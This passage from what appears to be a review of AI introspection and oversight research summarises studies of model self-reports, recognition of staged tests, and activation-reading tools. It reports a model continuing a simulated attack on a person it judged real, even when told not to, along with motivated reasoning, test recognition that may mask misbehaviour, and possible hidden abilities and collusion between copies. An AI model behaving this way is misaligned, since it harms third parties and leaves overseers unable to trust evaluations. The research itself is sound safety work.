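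Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

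This result shows that a model's judgment about an action poorly predicts whether it will take that action. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 mispredicted its own behavior, because the questions were about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred this from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which a human developer could just as well have written. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favored completing the task.

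### Expected benefits and risks

Researchers hope that reliable self-reports would give overseers information they can't easily get from outside the model. Naphade and colleagues suggest that models could describe their internal objectives and admit what they don't know. Hahami and colleagues think models could monitor themselves and flag deceptive reasoning. Atkinson and colleagues point to cases where an overseer can't easily check a report against what the model does. The behavior may be too rare to observe reliably, the output may be too long or complicated for a person to understand or, most fundamentally, the report may concern purely internal reasoning.

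Reports about uncertainty are closest to practical use, since GPT-5 was right about 95% of the economic facts it claimed to know. Reports about hidden effects of training are less reliable and have mostly needed specially trained adapters. Reports about goals are even harder to use, because researchers can usually verify them only if they gave the model the goal themselves.

Binder and colleagues also warn that models could recognize tests and coordinate. Naphade and colleagues share these concerns and add that a model might hide its abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* warns that methods for improving introspection could make false reports more convincing. Hahami and colleagues worry that an overseer could trust unreliable reports and miss a real problem. This last risk is the most immediate, because it doesn't require the model to have any self-knowledge. There is less evidence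 for the coordination risk, because training models to predict themselves did not consistently help copies coordinate in Binder and colleagues' experiments.

### Methods that need self-knowledge and methods that need its absence

| Oversight method | What it assumes | What would warn of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model about its goals or tendencies | The model knows them and reports them honestly | Its predictions move further from its measured behavior |
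| Passing a task to a person when the model is unsure | The model can tell when it is likely to be wrong | It makes more errors when it is confident |
| Training a model to disclose what it has learned | The model has information to disclose | It reports behaviors that tests show it doesn't have |
| Testing conduct in staged situations | The model can't tell a test from real use | Misbehavior falls as recognition of tests rises |
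| Changing activations during a test | The model doesn't notice the change | It detects more changes of the size that testers use |
| Having one copy of a model check another | The copies can't coordinate without communicating | Copies choose the same answer more often in coordination tests |

The first three methods need accurate self-knowledge, and the last three work better without it. The same result can therefore help one method and hurt another. If models became better at detecting injections, their reports about internal states might become more useful, but testers could no longer assume that their changes to a model's activations would go undetected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* suggests that testers might also benefit, because they could check whether the model had registered a change.

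The assumption that models can't recognize a staged test already looks weakest, though recognizing one depends more on knowledge of the situation than on self-knowledge. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while the newer Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognizing tests.

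When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test in 45% of its answers. It may have suspected this during the task without writing it down, or it may have worked it out only when asked.

### Reading activations instead of asking

An overseer who doesn't trust a model's answer can try to read its activations. In his paper on injected concepts, Lindsey suggested that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, might come to focus on building "lie detectors" for their self-reports. In December 2026, he described in *Interpretability team priorities update* how Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that can have an effect within about 18 months. One reason is concern that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally.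 Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

One way to read activations is to turn them into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of a model for this. The first copy, *V*, describes an activation *h* in words, and the second, *R*, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training makes the reconstruction error as small as possible:

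$$\text{error}=\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Other methods supported this finding. The tool can therefore catch some things a model leaves out of its reports.

Descriptions of a model's activations can also reveal information that the model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. The activations must have contained the relevant information, though the describing model may have made some of the inferences. The advantage may shrink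 for more capable models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

Reading activations has been less useful for predicting behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behavior. It had either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools that read activations, including the autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The autoencoders' descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behavior, but they explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

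Asking the model had no clear advantage on this task either, since the small models trained to predict their own behavior did no better than Opus working from the conversation alone.

The same kinds of tools had helped investigators find behaviors that researchers had fine-tuned into models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers the explanation that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only when the activations contain something the transcript doesn't. A secret learned in fine-tuning meets this condition, but the cause of an ordinary mistake may not.

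Asking a model what it would have done under different conditions may work better than reading its activations. In the hint experiments, a trained model could predict its answer by reusing the computation that produces it. An activation recorded with the hint present only reflects what happened with the hint. This may be why Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the autoencoders didn't make them better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

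The descriptions can also be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what it does. So a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that a description is true, just as a fluent self-report doesn't prove introspection. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones near the end of training, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

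Activation oracles, which are related tools that answer questions about a model's activations, give no measure of confidence with their answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested ways to add one, using models with a secret word. The best method was to have the oracle score each possible answer, but the overseer must list those answers in advance.

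Asking a model about its state and reading its internals with a tool would complement each other if they failed in different cases. In the hidden-state example, the model's report raises the probability of the state to 43%. If a tool with the same 20% and 3% rates also indicated the state, the probability would rise to 83%, provided the tool's errors were independent of the model's. The errors of natural language autoencoders may not be independent, because both parts of an autoencoder start as copies of the model it describes.
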